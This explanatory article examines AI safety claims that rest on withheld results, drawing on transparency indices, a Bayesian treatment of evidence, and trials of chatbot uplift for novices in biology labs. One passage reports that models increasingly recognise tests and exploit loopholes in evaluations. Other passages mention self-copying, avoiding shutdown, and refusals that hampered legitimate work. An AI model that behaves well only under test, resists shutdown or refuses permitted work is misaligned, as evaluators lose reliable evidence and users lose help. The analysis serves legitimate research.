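# Revising contested AI safety claims when the underlying results are unpublished or withheld

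## AI safety claims and the results behind them

A safety claim is a statement that an AI system is, or is not, dangerous, controllable or adequately safeguarded. Many such claims come from developers, the companies that train AI models, because they can test a model before anyone else has access to it. Developers report their tests in a system card, which they usually publish when they release the model. Some also issue a risk report, a written argument, with evidence, about how much risk their models pose. Regulators, customers and other researchers rely on these documents, but often see the conclusions and little of the material supporting them. A withheld result is a finding that the developer has left unpublished, redacted, delayed or shown only to chosen readers. Both alarming and reassuring claims can depend on withheld results, and in either case an outsider who doubts the claim has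 little to test it with.

### Descriptive and normative claims

"The model refused 94% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench" is a descriptive claim because it reports the result of a test, here one built on a standard set of harmful requests. "The model is safe enough to release" is a normative claim because it adds a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a claim is normative if the authors use it in their abstract, conclusion or policy discussion to argue for a deployment decision, or to argue that a danger threshold has been crossed or a safeguard is adequate. Under this rule, the 94% result is descriptive if a paper only reports it, but normative if the paper's conclusion uses it to argue for release.

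A reader who concludes from a score of 94% that a model is "safe enough" has to accept that the test prompts resemble what real attackers would send, that the scoring caught the harmful answers, that the tested version is the one on sale, and that a 6% failure rate is tolerable. The score doesn't establish any of these premises. Anyone who wants to dispute the normative claim has to examine them, but they belong to the part of the work that developers publish least.

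Vishwarupe and colleagues limit their proposal to highly capable general-purpose models and to claims likely to inform governance, standards or procurement. They define such models by the amount of computation used in training, with thresholds taken from the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. The proposal also covers any paper, whatever the size of the model, that reports a test for help with weapons of mass destruction, autonomous hacking, self-replication or strategic deception, "regardless of headline finding". Under that wording, a paper would have to give readers the same evidence whether it reported a dangerous capability or the absence of one.

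### What an outsider needs to check a claim

Artefacts are the things an outsider needs to check a result: prompts, data, code, scoring rules, transcripts, and the model itself. Which matter most depends on the claim. The first two rows of the table below follow a table by Vishwarupe and colleagues. The third comes from an example they invented to show what a developer would give confidential reviewers. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and "uplift" is the extra help a model gives someone trying to make one.

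| Claim | Example | Artefacts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness score | The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts | Prompt set, instructions for judging answers, exact model version, scoring rubric |
| Red-team summary (a report by people hired to attack the model) | An external team found no CBRN uplift above the threshold | Test protocol, the threshold and the reason for it, scope of the test set |
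| Below a danger threshold | The model stays under "medium uplift" on 2,400 in-house CBRN prompts | All prompts and their origin, the judging model's prompts and rubrics, the threshold and the reason for it, the score on each prompt |

Vishwarupe and colleagues find that developers typically withhold the prompt set and rater instructions behind harmlessness scores. Developers almost never publish the protocol behind red-team summaries or the reasoning for the threshold. The second gap is arguably worse, because a reader who knows that a model fell below a threshold, but not what the threshold was or why it was chosen, has learned very little about how dangerous the model is.

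The invented example also includes a scope statement describing how the fictional developer ran the test. The developer tested a version with its refusals relaxed and its other safeguards off, which would make the model look more dangerous than the public product. It also gave the model no agent software, the tools and code that let a model carry out a task over many steps, which could make the model look less dangerous than it would be in skilled hands. And it never estimated how often the judging model made mistakes. From the score alone, a reader could not tell whether the test overstated or understated the danger.

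Scientists can use such material for reproduction, replication or peer review. Reproduction means rerunning the original analysis with the original data and code, so it depends most on the developer's own files. Replication means repeating a study with newly collected data to see whether the finding recurs. A replicator can write new prompts, but still needs a description of the method that is detailed enough to follow and, for most questions, a way to run the model. In peer review, other specialists read and criticize a study, usually before a journal or conference accepts it.

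Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that in most of machine learning, the norm of disclosure grows stronger as a claim becomes more consequential, while in frontier AI safety it often grows weaker. They call this an "evidential inversion" and propose three tiers of disclosure as a remedy. To illustrate the inversion, they rank five kinds of claim by consequence. Results on ImageNet, an old image-recognition test, matter moderately at most and come with code, weights and a fixed test set. General-knowledge benchmarks matter somewhat more, and developers often release the prompts. Safety evaluations matter a good deal, but developers tend to report them as a summary statistic, and they tend to report red-team findings on CBRN uplift as prose with no protocol. The overall verdict on systemic risk ranks highest because it can shape regulation, yet Vishwarupe and colleagues put its reproducibility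 at "near zero".

These ratings are the authors' own judgements, in a paper written to persuade a conference to change its rules. The authors drew on published transparency scores, but nobody has measured reproducibility across the five categories on one scale.

### Forms of withholding

The most complete form is the study that a developer runs and never publishes. From outside, it looks the same as a study that nobody ran. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its v3.2 model, its system card made no mention of safety tests before release, and Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* conceded that the company might have run them and kept quiet: "we have no way to know". (The same article went on to speak of DeepSeek's "apparent negligence", which is more than the silence could support.)

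In a milder and probably the most familiar case, a developer publishes a score but not the method behind it. Later evidence can at least contradict the score, but without the prompts and the rubric, nobody can tell whether a conflicting result exposes an error or comes from a different test.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, commits in its safety policy to publish risk reports with as few redactions as it can and to give external reviewers private versions. For its Claude Mythos Preview model of April 2026, readers had a technical report, a risk assessment and evaluations by two British bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security. Key sections of the risk report were still redacted, and Vishwarupe and colleagues judge that third parties could not reproduce the safety-relevant claims. They chose the case because they regard it as the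 most cooperative disclosure regime that can currently be observed.

Delay is harder to classify, since the result eventually comes out. The harm depends on when it does. A safety result that appears months after launch can correct the record, but too late for anyone who had to decide at launch whether to use the model.

Finally, a developer may publish its findings but withhold the model. In November 2026 OpenAI restricted its cybersecurity model to vetted users, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026). People who have not been vetted cannot check claims about the model by trying it. Partial access is far more common. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as summarised in Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), found that developers rarely shared training code and most often released models through an API,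 which lets customers send prompts while the model stays on the company's servers.

When a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone with the hardware can download and test it. CAISI, a US government body that tests AI models, assessed the hacking ability of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, without needing the developer's results. It concluded that the model probably led all open-weight models in hacking ability at its release but fell well short of the strongest closed American ones. But Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with its data recipe, the account of what went into training. It also found that the four models at the top of one widely used ranking in September 2026 were all closed, so outsiders have the least access to the models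 whose capabilities raise the hardest questions.

### How much developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest measure of disclosure. The researchers scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, from training data to whistleblower policy. The average score was 40.69 out of 100, usually reported as 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The Index measures what a company tells the public about its flagship model, so a high score is not evidence that the model is safe.

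A few of the indicators directly concern safety claims. Twelve of the 13 companies published results on what their models can do, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that Wan and colleagues require for an evaluation to count as reproducible. Only four companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and reported the results at release, and of these only IBM made a risk evaluation reproducible. Three published evidence on whether their safeguards worked. None did so reproducibly, and none adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, which can inflate a score.

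These counts give mixed support for the evidential inversion. Developers do report risk results much less often than capability results, with four companies reporting the former and twelve the latter. But reproducible evaluations of either kind are rare. One of the four companies that reported risk results made its risk evaluation reproducible, and two of the twelve that reported capability results did so for their capability evaluations. These numbers are too small for a meaningful comparison, so they do not show that a published risk result is harder to rerun than a published capability score.

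The Index's average scores for 2024 and 2025, 58 and 40, are not directly comparable, though many accounts present the difference as a collapse in openness. For 2025, Wan and colleagues wrote 55 of the 100 indicators afresh, kept only nine unchanged and made several stricter. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* cautions readers about the new criteria when it reports the two averages. The set of companies also changed, and only seven submitted their own reports, down from 14. The researchers searched public documents for the other six. Some of the decline does reflect reduced disclosure. AI21 Labs, one of the better scorers, disclosed its training computation, energy use and emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. The 2025 edition is also becoming out of date, because it covers flagship models as of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. Exame's *Transparência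 das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) was still reporting it as the current edition in October 2026.

The Indian Express reported that SemiAnalysis, a research firm in California, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. For 31 of them, or 3.6%, the firm found a published safety result that it could match to the specific model. Nine of those had a result at or before launch, and results for the other 22 apparently came later. The firm found no safety disclosure for 813 of the models.

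The 3.6% depends heavily on how the firm counted. *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (Arab48, 2026) reports that the 857 comprised 741 product models and 116 research models, and that the researchers searched model cards, release notes and technical reports for each. They accepted a number or a substantive finding on matters such as harmful output, privacy or dangerous capabilities, but rejected general statements that a company had tested or safety-trained a model. For instance, DeepSeek's public statement that it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks did not count. The researchers also did not extend a result for a main model to its other sizes and versions. A developer that tested one flagship and released it in eight sizes would show one match in eight, so the 3.6% probably understates the share of model families with some published test. SemiAnalysis warned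 against ranking the companies by their percentages, because they name and divide their versions differently, and said that failing to find a result does not prove that nobody ran a test.

The firm gave no comparable figure for American developers. The leading ones have published system cards or safety reports for some major launches, but nobody has applied the same count to their smaller releases, so the 3.6% figure cannot be used to compare the two countries. A separate finding, which depends less on the counting method, was that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public test results covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks.

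### Reasons for withholding

Developers and their defenders cite the risk of misuse as their first reason for withholding results, and critics largely accept that risk. Vishwarupe and colleagues agree that test prompts, techniques for drawing out dangerous abilities, and the software for measuring them may all be sensitive, and that some material on biological or chemical weapons may be too hazardous even for confidential review. The argument is much weaker for information such as why a developer chose a particular threshold or what qualifications its raters had, which seems unlikely to help a terrorist.

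Security is a related reason for withholding information. Anthropic and Google cited it for not disclosing information on some of the Index's indicators. Both still disclosed enough about how they protect their model weights from theft to earn the point for that indicator, as did six other companies. Wan and colleagues think disclosure at that level does little or no harm to security.

On trade secrets, the same researchers suggest that companies see their computing infrastructure as a competitive advantage and deliberately withhold details about it. That would better explain silence about how a model was built than silence about how it behaved in a safety test. There is a little direct testimony that the effort of writing up results also deters disclosure. One company declined to take part in the Index, saying its team was too busy to prepare a report. Another said that this type of transparency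 does not suit companies that sell to businesses, which is an odd defence because the three highest scorers all sell to businesses.

The motives that outsiders suspect are harder to document, since few companies would admit to them. Liability has the strongest circumstantial evidence. Wan and colleagues point out that capability results help to sell a model, whereas a published risk could help a plaintiff who later suffers harm from it. One would expect the gap between twelve companies and four if lawyers influenced what was published, but also if risk tests were more sensitive. Litigation can be expensive, as when Anthropic settled one copyright suit, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion, but that suit bears on openness about training data and only by analogy on safety results.

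The evidence that companies withhold results to protect their reputations consists mostly of former employees' accounts of pressure against publishing unwelcome findings. Fear of regulation is the motive with the weakest support. In the Index, companies tend to disclose more on subjects where regulators already expect it, and signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI score slightly higher than other companies. In China, according to SemiAnalysis, the binding rules mainly govern applications and do not require frontier developers to publish risk assessments based on what a model can do. The lack of a requirement would explain Chinese developers' silence about as well as fear of regulation would.

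Wan and colleagues attribute secrecy mainly to companies' own choices. Transparency scores ranged from 14 to 95 among companies in the same industry with broadly similar legal and competitive pressures, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that outside pressure forces them to be secretive. IBM's score may be of limited use as a precedent, though. The company put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, and a developer of a modest system has fewer dangerous test results to protect than one whose model might help build a weapon.

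## How later evidence reopens a disputed claim

A reader who accepted a developer's claim may later come across an outside test or a leaked document. How far they should change their mind depends on how sure they were to begin with, and on how likely the new evidence is if the claim is true compared with if it is false. Bayes' rule combines the two, and it works the same way for claims of danger and claims of safety.

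### Odds and likelihood ratios

In its simplest form the rule, known as Bayes' theorem, is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how much more probable a person thinks one hypothesis is than its rival before seeing the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the first hypothesis is true than if the rival is. The posterior odds are the odds the person should assign after seeing the evidence.

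Suppose a reader thinks there is a 25% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, so the odds are 1 to 3. An outside group then runs a test. A model with the ability would pass 80% of the time, and a model without it would pass 10% of the time by luck. If the model passes, the likelihood ratio is 80/10, or 8, so the odds become 8 to 3 and the probability rises to 73%. If it fails, the likelihood ratio is 20/90, and the probability drops to about 7%.

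Before the test, the reader should expect a pass with probability 27.5% and a failure with probability 72.5%. The two posterior probabilities, weighted by those chances, average to the original 25%. To be consistent, a reader whose estimate of the danger would rise after an alarming result must therefore lower it after a reassuring one. A reader who plans to dismiss every reassuring result has to treat alarming results from the same tests as uninformative too.

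The reader in this example knew how often the test gives the wrong answer. A developer that publishes only "the model failed our test" leaves out both error rates, so readers have to guess them.

### Rebutting and undercutting defeaters

A defeater is new information that removes the support for a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* defines two kinds, which the philosopher John Pollock distinguished. A rebutting defeater gives a reason to believe that the conclusion is false. An undercutting defeater gives a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion in this case. If a wall looks red and a trustworthy friend says it is white, that rebuts the belief that it is red. If the friend instead says that a red lamp is shining on it, the wall may still be red, but its appearance is no longer a reason to think so.

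If a developer says its model refuses 94% of harmful prompts, an outside test in which the model answers half of a similar set would rebut the claim. Discovering that the scoring program had counted polite but harmful answers as refusals would undercut it. In terms of odds, a rebuttal adds a new likelihood ratio that counts against the claim, while an undercutter moves the old evidence's ratio back towards 1, returning the reader to roughly what they believed before they saw the score. Discrediting evidence that a model is safe, or that it is dangerous, therefore doesn't show the opposite.

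Scott Sturgeon holds that an undercutter has force only when combined with a belief about what the original belief is based on, whereas a rebuttal works alone. Casullo (2016), in *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters*, rejects that contrast. Whoever is right, something like Sturgeon's point holds in practice for withheld results. An outsider needs to know how the developer ran a test to discredit it, so a score published without its method is hard to undercut.

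According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pollock also held that a conclusion is warranted only in light of all of one's evidence. This rules out picking the one study that suits an argument, or counting the same test twice because two documents describe it. Readers can use only the evidence they have, and a developer has more, so the two may reach different conclusions without either reasoning badly.

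### Claims of absence

One genuine transcript showing a behaviour refutes the claim that no model behaves that way, even if ten thousand other transcripts don't show it. Outsiders need the prompts and the model version to check that the transcript is genuine.

The strength of a claim that an AI system lacks a dangerous ability depends on how likely the tests were to detect it. If a test never raises a false alarm and detects the ability 90% of the time when it exists, finding nothing gives a likelihood ratio of 10 to 1 in favour of absence. If the test detects the ability only 20% of the time, the ratio is 1.25 to 1, which is very weak evidence. A developer could describe either result as "we found no evidence of the ability". Repeating the weaker test adds little if it would miss the ability for the same reason each time.

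Safety tests may be becoming less likely to detect unsafe behaviour. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. An unsafe model that behaves well because it has recognised the test would produce the same result as a safe one.

Many disputed claims can't be settled by a single counterexample. One is the claim that chatbots help novices do laboratory work. A novice who succeeds with a chatbot might have succeeded without it, so only a comparison between a group that has a chatbot and a group that doesn't can settle the question.

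### Beliefs and decisions

Beliefs can shift with every new piece of evidence, but a decision should change only when the evidence makes another option better and there is still time to switch. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million and would prevent $1 billion of harm if a model could help an attacker. The safeguard is worth its cost if the probability that the model could help is above 0.1%. Even if a study lowers that probability from 20% to 5%, the developer should keep the safeguard.

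According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Later evidence that the help was small would reopen the question of how much the models help, but it would be a reason to reconsider the safeguards only if it pushed the probability of meaningful help below the level that had justified them.

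Whether a developer can reverse the decision also matters. In *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), published by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, a co-author of the trial described below argues that it is sometimes acceptable to release a model first and run a long trial afterwards. If the trial goes badly, the developer of a closed model can tighten its safeguards. The argument fails when a release cannot be reversed, as when people have already downloaded the model's weights. Restrictions are usually easier to undo than releases, but they have drawbacks, such as models refusing to answer legitimate scientific questions.

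### Do chatbots help novices with laboratory biology?

The early evidence came from demonstrations without a control group. In 2023 Soice and colleagues described an exercise in which students with no scientific training obtained worrying advice about pandemic pathogens from chatbots. The exercise showed that the chatbots would give such advice, but not how much the students could have found with a search engine.

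RAND and OpenAI added control groups in 2024. RAND, an American research institute, had people plan a biological attack with or without a chatbot and found no significant difference in the quality of the plans. Some of its participants lost time because the chatbots refused to answer. OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, giving half of them a research version of GPT-4 that refused fewer requests. With the model, the biologists' answers scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale and the students' scored 0.25 points higher, but neither gain was statistically significant. Participants in both studies only wrote plans and answers, so neither study could show whether a novice would succeed in a lab.

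At the end of that year, a review by Sara Hooker of Cohere Labs and others concluded that current models did not appear to pose an immediate risk, and called the existing studies immature and often speculative. That conclusion was soon out of date. By early 2025, METR reports, OpenAI's o3 model was outperforming 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In May 2025, according to the forum post *How to solve AI biosecurity*, Anthropic published a trial in which people with access to Claude Opus 4 did 2.53 times as well as a control group at planning how to acquire a biological weapon. The trial still tested only planning, and Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* pointed out that such tests could not answer sceptics who thought the real obstacles were physical, and that physical trials were probably needed.

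### The 2025 laboratory trial

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI in biology, ran the largest such trial. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, and an independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use chatbots and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked for eight weeks, without human guidance, on five tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The chatbots were the leading models at the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

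The researchers registered their main measure in advance, the share of participants who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with chatbots did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with chatbots either halving or doubling a novice's chances.

The trial's headline result was that chatbots made no significant difference, which is easy to read as "chatbots make no difference". A likelihood ratio shows how strongly the result supports that reading. For each of three hypotheses, the table gives the probability that exactly four of 77 novices would finish with a chatbot, assuming that 6% would finish without one.

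| Effect of the chatbots | Success rate with a chatbot | Expected number out of 77 | Probability of exactly four |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 4.6 | 19.2% |
| 1.4 times the baseline | 8.4% | 6.5 | 11.1% |
| Double the baseline | 12% | 9.2 | 2.5% |

The first probability is about 7.7 times the third, so the result favours "no effect" over "doubling" by that ratio, which is fairly strong evidence against a large effect. The result favours "no effect" over "1.4 times" by only about 1.7 to 1, so someone who thought before the trial that a modest benefit was twice as likely as none should still lean slightly towards the benefit.

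Even the ratio of 7.7 to 1 overstates the evidence against doubling, because the 6% baseline is an estimate based on five successes. If each hypothesis is given the baseline that best fits the results from both groups, the ratio against doubling falls to about 2.6 to 1, and the ratio against a 1.4-fold effect falls to about 1.4 to 1. A reader who initially thought doubling was three times as likely as no effect would find no effect more likely using the fixed 6% baseline, but would consider the two about equally likely using the fitted baselines.

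Researchers learned less from the trial than they had hoped because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without chatbots and 40% with them, which would have given them a 90% chance of detecting the difference. At the rates they saw, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If they had reported only that the difference was not significant, readers could have drawn a likelihood ratio of roughly 1.5 to 1 against an effect of that size. Readers could learn more than that because Hong and colleagues also published the four counts.

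The other measures in the trial mostly point towards a small benefit from chatbots. On the core task that participants found easiest, 68.8% of those with chatbots succeeded, against 55.3% of those without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. People with chatbots were ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that chatbots raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered. But it is still evidence, and a modest benefit seems the best single guess for those models.

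Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which made their work easier than a real project. But they had only four hours of training in using chatbots, and 40% of the chatbot group never uploaded an image. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot.

In the same month, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) reported a very different result in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The two results are compatible because this study tested answers on a screen, while the earlier result concerns work at a bench. Together they suggest that a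 large gain in written answers can shrink a great deal when novices have to carry them out.

### Why the question is open again

One popular explanation for the shrinkage was tacit knowledge, meaning skill acquired only by practice. If novices failed because they lacked this skill, better chatbots would not help them much. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, tested that explanation against the participants' notebooks and chatbot transcripts. They looked at a task that begins with a choice made entirely on a computer. In the chatbot group, 60 people reached that choice. Hong and colleagues had recorded 56 of them as choosing correctly, but only 12 of them as completing the task. On those figures, most of the failures happened during the physical lab work.

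The notebooks were evidence against this. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 people had worked from a wrong choice, often on a chatbot's advice, and four more had made the right choice but used the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, and 12 of them (41%) did. The 41% may overstate how well the whole group would have done with the right choice and method, because people who chose well may also have been more careful at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the others might have failed anyway.

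The analysts' finding is an undercutting defeater. It removes much of the support for people's inference from the published success rates that manual skill would keep protecting the public as chatbots improved, but it does not dispute the rates themselves, 5.2% and 6.6%. The analysts needed the notebooks and transcripts to discover this because the published rates could not have revealed it.

They also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that had misled participants, and cope better with badly written questions. This is a better reason to reopen the dispute than another high test score, because it bears more directly on whether the next group of novices would do better. In April 2026 SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that took part in the reanalysis, tested two unreleased versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found that they beat all its expert human scores on tests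 of knowledge, with less conclusive results on longer practical tasks. But o3 had also beaten most experts on such tests, and the 2025 trial, which included o3 among its chatbots, did not find a large effect in the laboratory.

It still doesn't show that they would. Rodriguez and colleagues describe trials with newer models as future work. Such trials are slow. According to METR, the 2025 one cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and developers launched four new frontier models during the trial. Its co-author wants a similar trial about twice a year, to check whether the quicker tests can be trusted between trials.

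The forum post *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that the dispute has focused on the wrong people, because chatbots' help to experts matters more than their help to novices and will come first. If so, even a large and precise trial of novices could not show that chatbots add little to the risk overall. METR expects trials with teams of experts to be much harder to run.

### The studies that outsiders cannot weigh

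Developers have published little that would help. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) looked for controlled trials with human participants at Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI, and credited only Anthropic with reporting one. It evidently left out OpenAI's 2024 GPT-4 study. Anthropic had given groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. With groups that small, a few unusually able participants could shift the result, so an outsider would want the individual scores. Meta's model card for Llama 4 refers to tests of whether the model could help people use such weapons but gives no results. For the other companies, the lack of published trials is by itself weak evidence either way.

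Governments also withhold results, including alarming ones. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers tests of more than 30 models. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports the institute's findings that AI makes non-experts almost five times as likely to write feasible instructions for recreating a virus, and that novices with access to AI succeeded at hard laboratory tasks in internal studies. The second finding seems to conflict with Active Site's trial. But the institute had until then shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, and its public report gives only selected aggregate figures. Without the number of participants and the success rate of a control group, nobody outside the institute can work out a likelihood ratio like those in the table. The claim may well be right, but readers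 should hold it to the same standard as a developer's claim that its own unpublished trial found no danger.

Active Site did publish, but it first needed authorisation from an advisory board that assessed the ethical risks. Two of the trial's funders each had a representative on the board, and one of these funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. Hong and colleagues disclosed this arrangement, which at least lets readers take it into account, and they say the funders had no authority over the trial's design or conduct.

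### How far experts changed their minds

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has measured how people revise their beliefs in practice, as opposed to how they should under Bayes' theorem. Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues (2024) describe the experiment in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*. In April and May 2023, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics considered whether AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The two groups read, argued and made forecasts over eight weeks, and the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project.

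The worried and sceptical groups barely converged. The median worried participant's estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the median sceptic's rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The first shift looks far larger, but in terms of odds both were small and roughly equal, equivalent to evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.3 for the worried group and 1.2 for the sceptics. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to give AI risk after GPT-4, rather than to the debate.

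Participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers should bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The median pair of participants had forecasts 22.7 percentage points apart. They expected learning the answer to narrow that gap by only about 5% on average, to about 21.5 points.

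Two groups can reason correctly from the same evidence and still move further apart. The worried group began with odds of about 1 to 3 (25%) and the sceptics with odds of about 1 to 999 (0.1%). Suppose both saw evidence of danger and agreed that its likelihood ratio was 10. The worried group would rise to 77% and the sceptics to 1%, widening the gap between them from 25 points to 76. Shared evidence brings such groups together only when it is overwhelming, or when they disagree about what it means and one side turns out to be wrong.

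The experiment involved 22 people chosen because they disagreed, so it provides little evidence about experts in general. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, also helped find the worried participants. Still, the sceptics said that theoretical arguments had done little to persuade them and that demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would. If developers withhold the results of such demonstrations, the sceptics will lack the kind of evidence they said would persuade them.

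The 2025 laboratory trial let the institute compare forecasts with a real result. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the outcome before they were told it. The median forecast was that 12% of novices would finish the core tasks without chatbots and 27% would finish with them. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%. At 27%, about 21 people in the chatbot group would have finished, but four did. The virologists were the least accurate, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%, and the superforecasters were the most accurate, with 8% and 16%, although the groups were small and the differences between them uncertain.

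Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The surprising result about novices in a laboratory cut the median estimate by about a third, from 0.3% to 0.2%. That seems sensible, given how many other things have to happen before an outbreak.

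The forecasters also said their median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial with newer models found that 25% of people with chatbots succeeded, against 5% without. They didn't expect that result soon. Their median forecast for the chatbot group's success rate was 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. They made those forecasts before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how many of the novices had been following bad advice.

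## How publication and peer review expose a claim to correction

Rodriguez and colleagues could correct a common reading of the 2025 laboratory trial partly because Hong and colleagues had written it up, putting the tasks, the counts and the registered measure on record. A published study records what its authors claimed, how they reached the claim, when they made it and who is responsible for it, so critics and authors can argue about the same claim.

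### What publication fixes

Anyone can compare, for example, what DeepSeek claimed about its reasoning model R1 before and after peer review. The preprint server still hosts the 22 January 2025 version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) and a much longer one from 4 January 2026, and its record links to the version that *Nature* published in between.

Critics can object without the authors' permission, and their objections stay attached to the work. A journal that learns of an error can publish a correction linked to the paper. If the error invalidates the findings, the journal can retract the paper, normally leaving the text online under a notice. Critics can also publish a reply, and R1 has received at least one. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a post on a site run by *Nature*'s publisher, describes a critique of the paper over possible contamination of its training data, limited safety tests,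 and the review process.

A system card also has a date and a company's name on it, but the developer hosts the file and can replace it, with or without noting what changed. No editor can require a correction, and usually no named person is responsible for a particular test.

### Merton, Longino and the system card

In 1942 the American sociologist Robert Merton listed "organised scepticism" among the norms of science, meaning that scientists should suspend judgement until the evidence is in and then test every claim logically and empirically. The scepticism is organised because referees, journals and rival laboratories routinely question claims, which works even when individual scientists are vain or stubborn about their own results. Merton also held that findings belong to the scientific community, and he regarded secrecy as the opposite of that norm.

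In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) and *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002), the philosopher Helen Longino set out four conditions a community must meet for criticism to improve its beliefs. It must have recognised public venues for criticism. It must take criticism up, so that beliefs change in response. Critics and authors must share some public standards they can appeal to. And intellectual authority must be roughly equal, so that a view prevails because of the arguments for it and not because of its holder's power. Longino later called this "tempered" equality, to allow for differences in expertise.

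System cards do best at providing venues for criticism, though not very well. Anyone may criticize a card on a blog or in a preprint, but no journal or conference is responsible for publishing the criticism alongside it. The developer decides whether to take up the criticism. System cards do worse on shared standards, since each developer sets its own danger thresholds and often keeps its reasons private. Equality of authority is hardest to achieve when one side holds all the transcripts, because a critic who knows more biology than the developer's staff may still lose the argument for lack of data.

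### What outside readers found in developers' reports

Developers' reports from the first half of 2025 showed the lack of shared standards. OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, which would have put them in its "high" risk category. Of the four biology tests it reported for its o3 model, o3 matched or beat human experts on three and did so well on the fourth that OpenAI thought the test could measure little further improvement. OpenAI did not explain why these results put o3 just below the "high" threshold, or what result would have put it above.

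Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have dangerous abilities in this area, citing scores on six multiple-choice tests but no human score for comparison. Anthropic gave thresholds for many of its tests of Claude Sonnet 4 but mostly did not explain what crossing one would mean. These conclusions may have been correct. But unless a developer states in advance which results would change its mind, a critic cannot show that the results contradict its conclusion.

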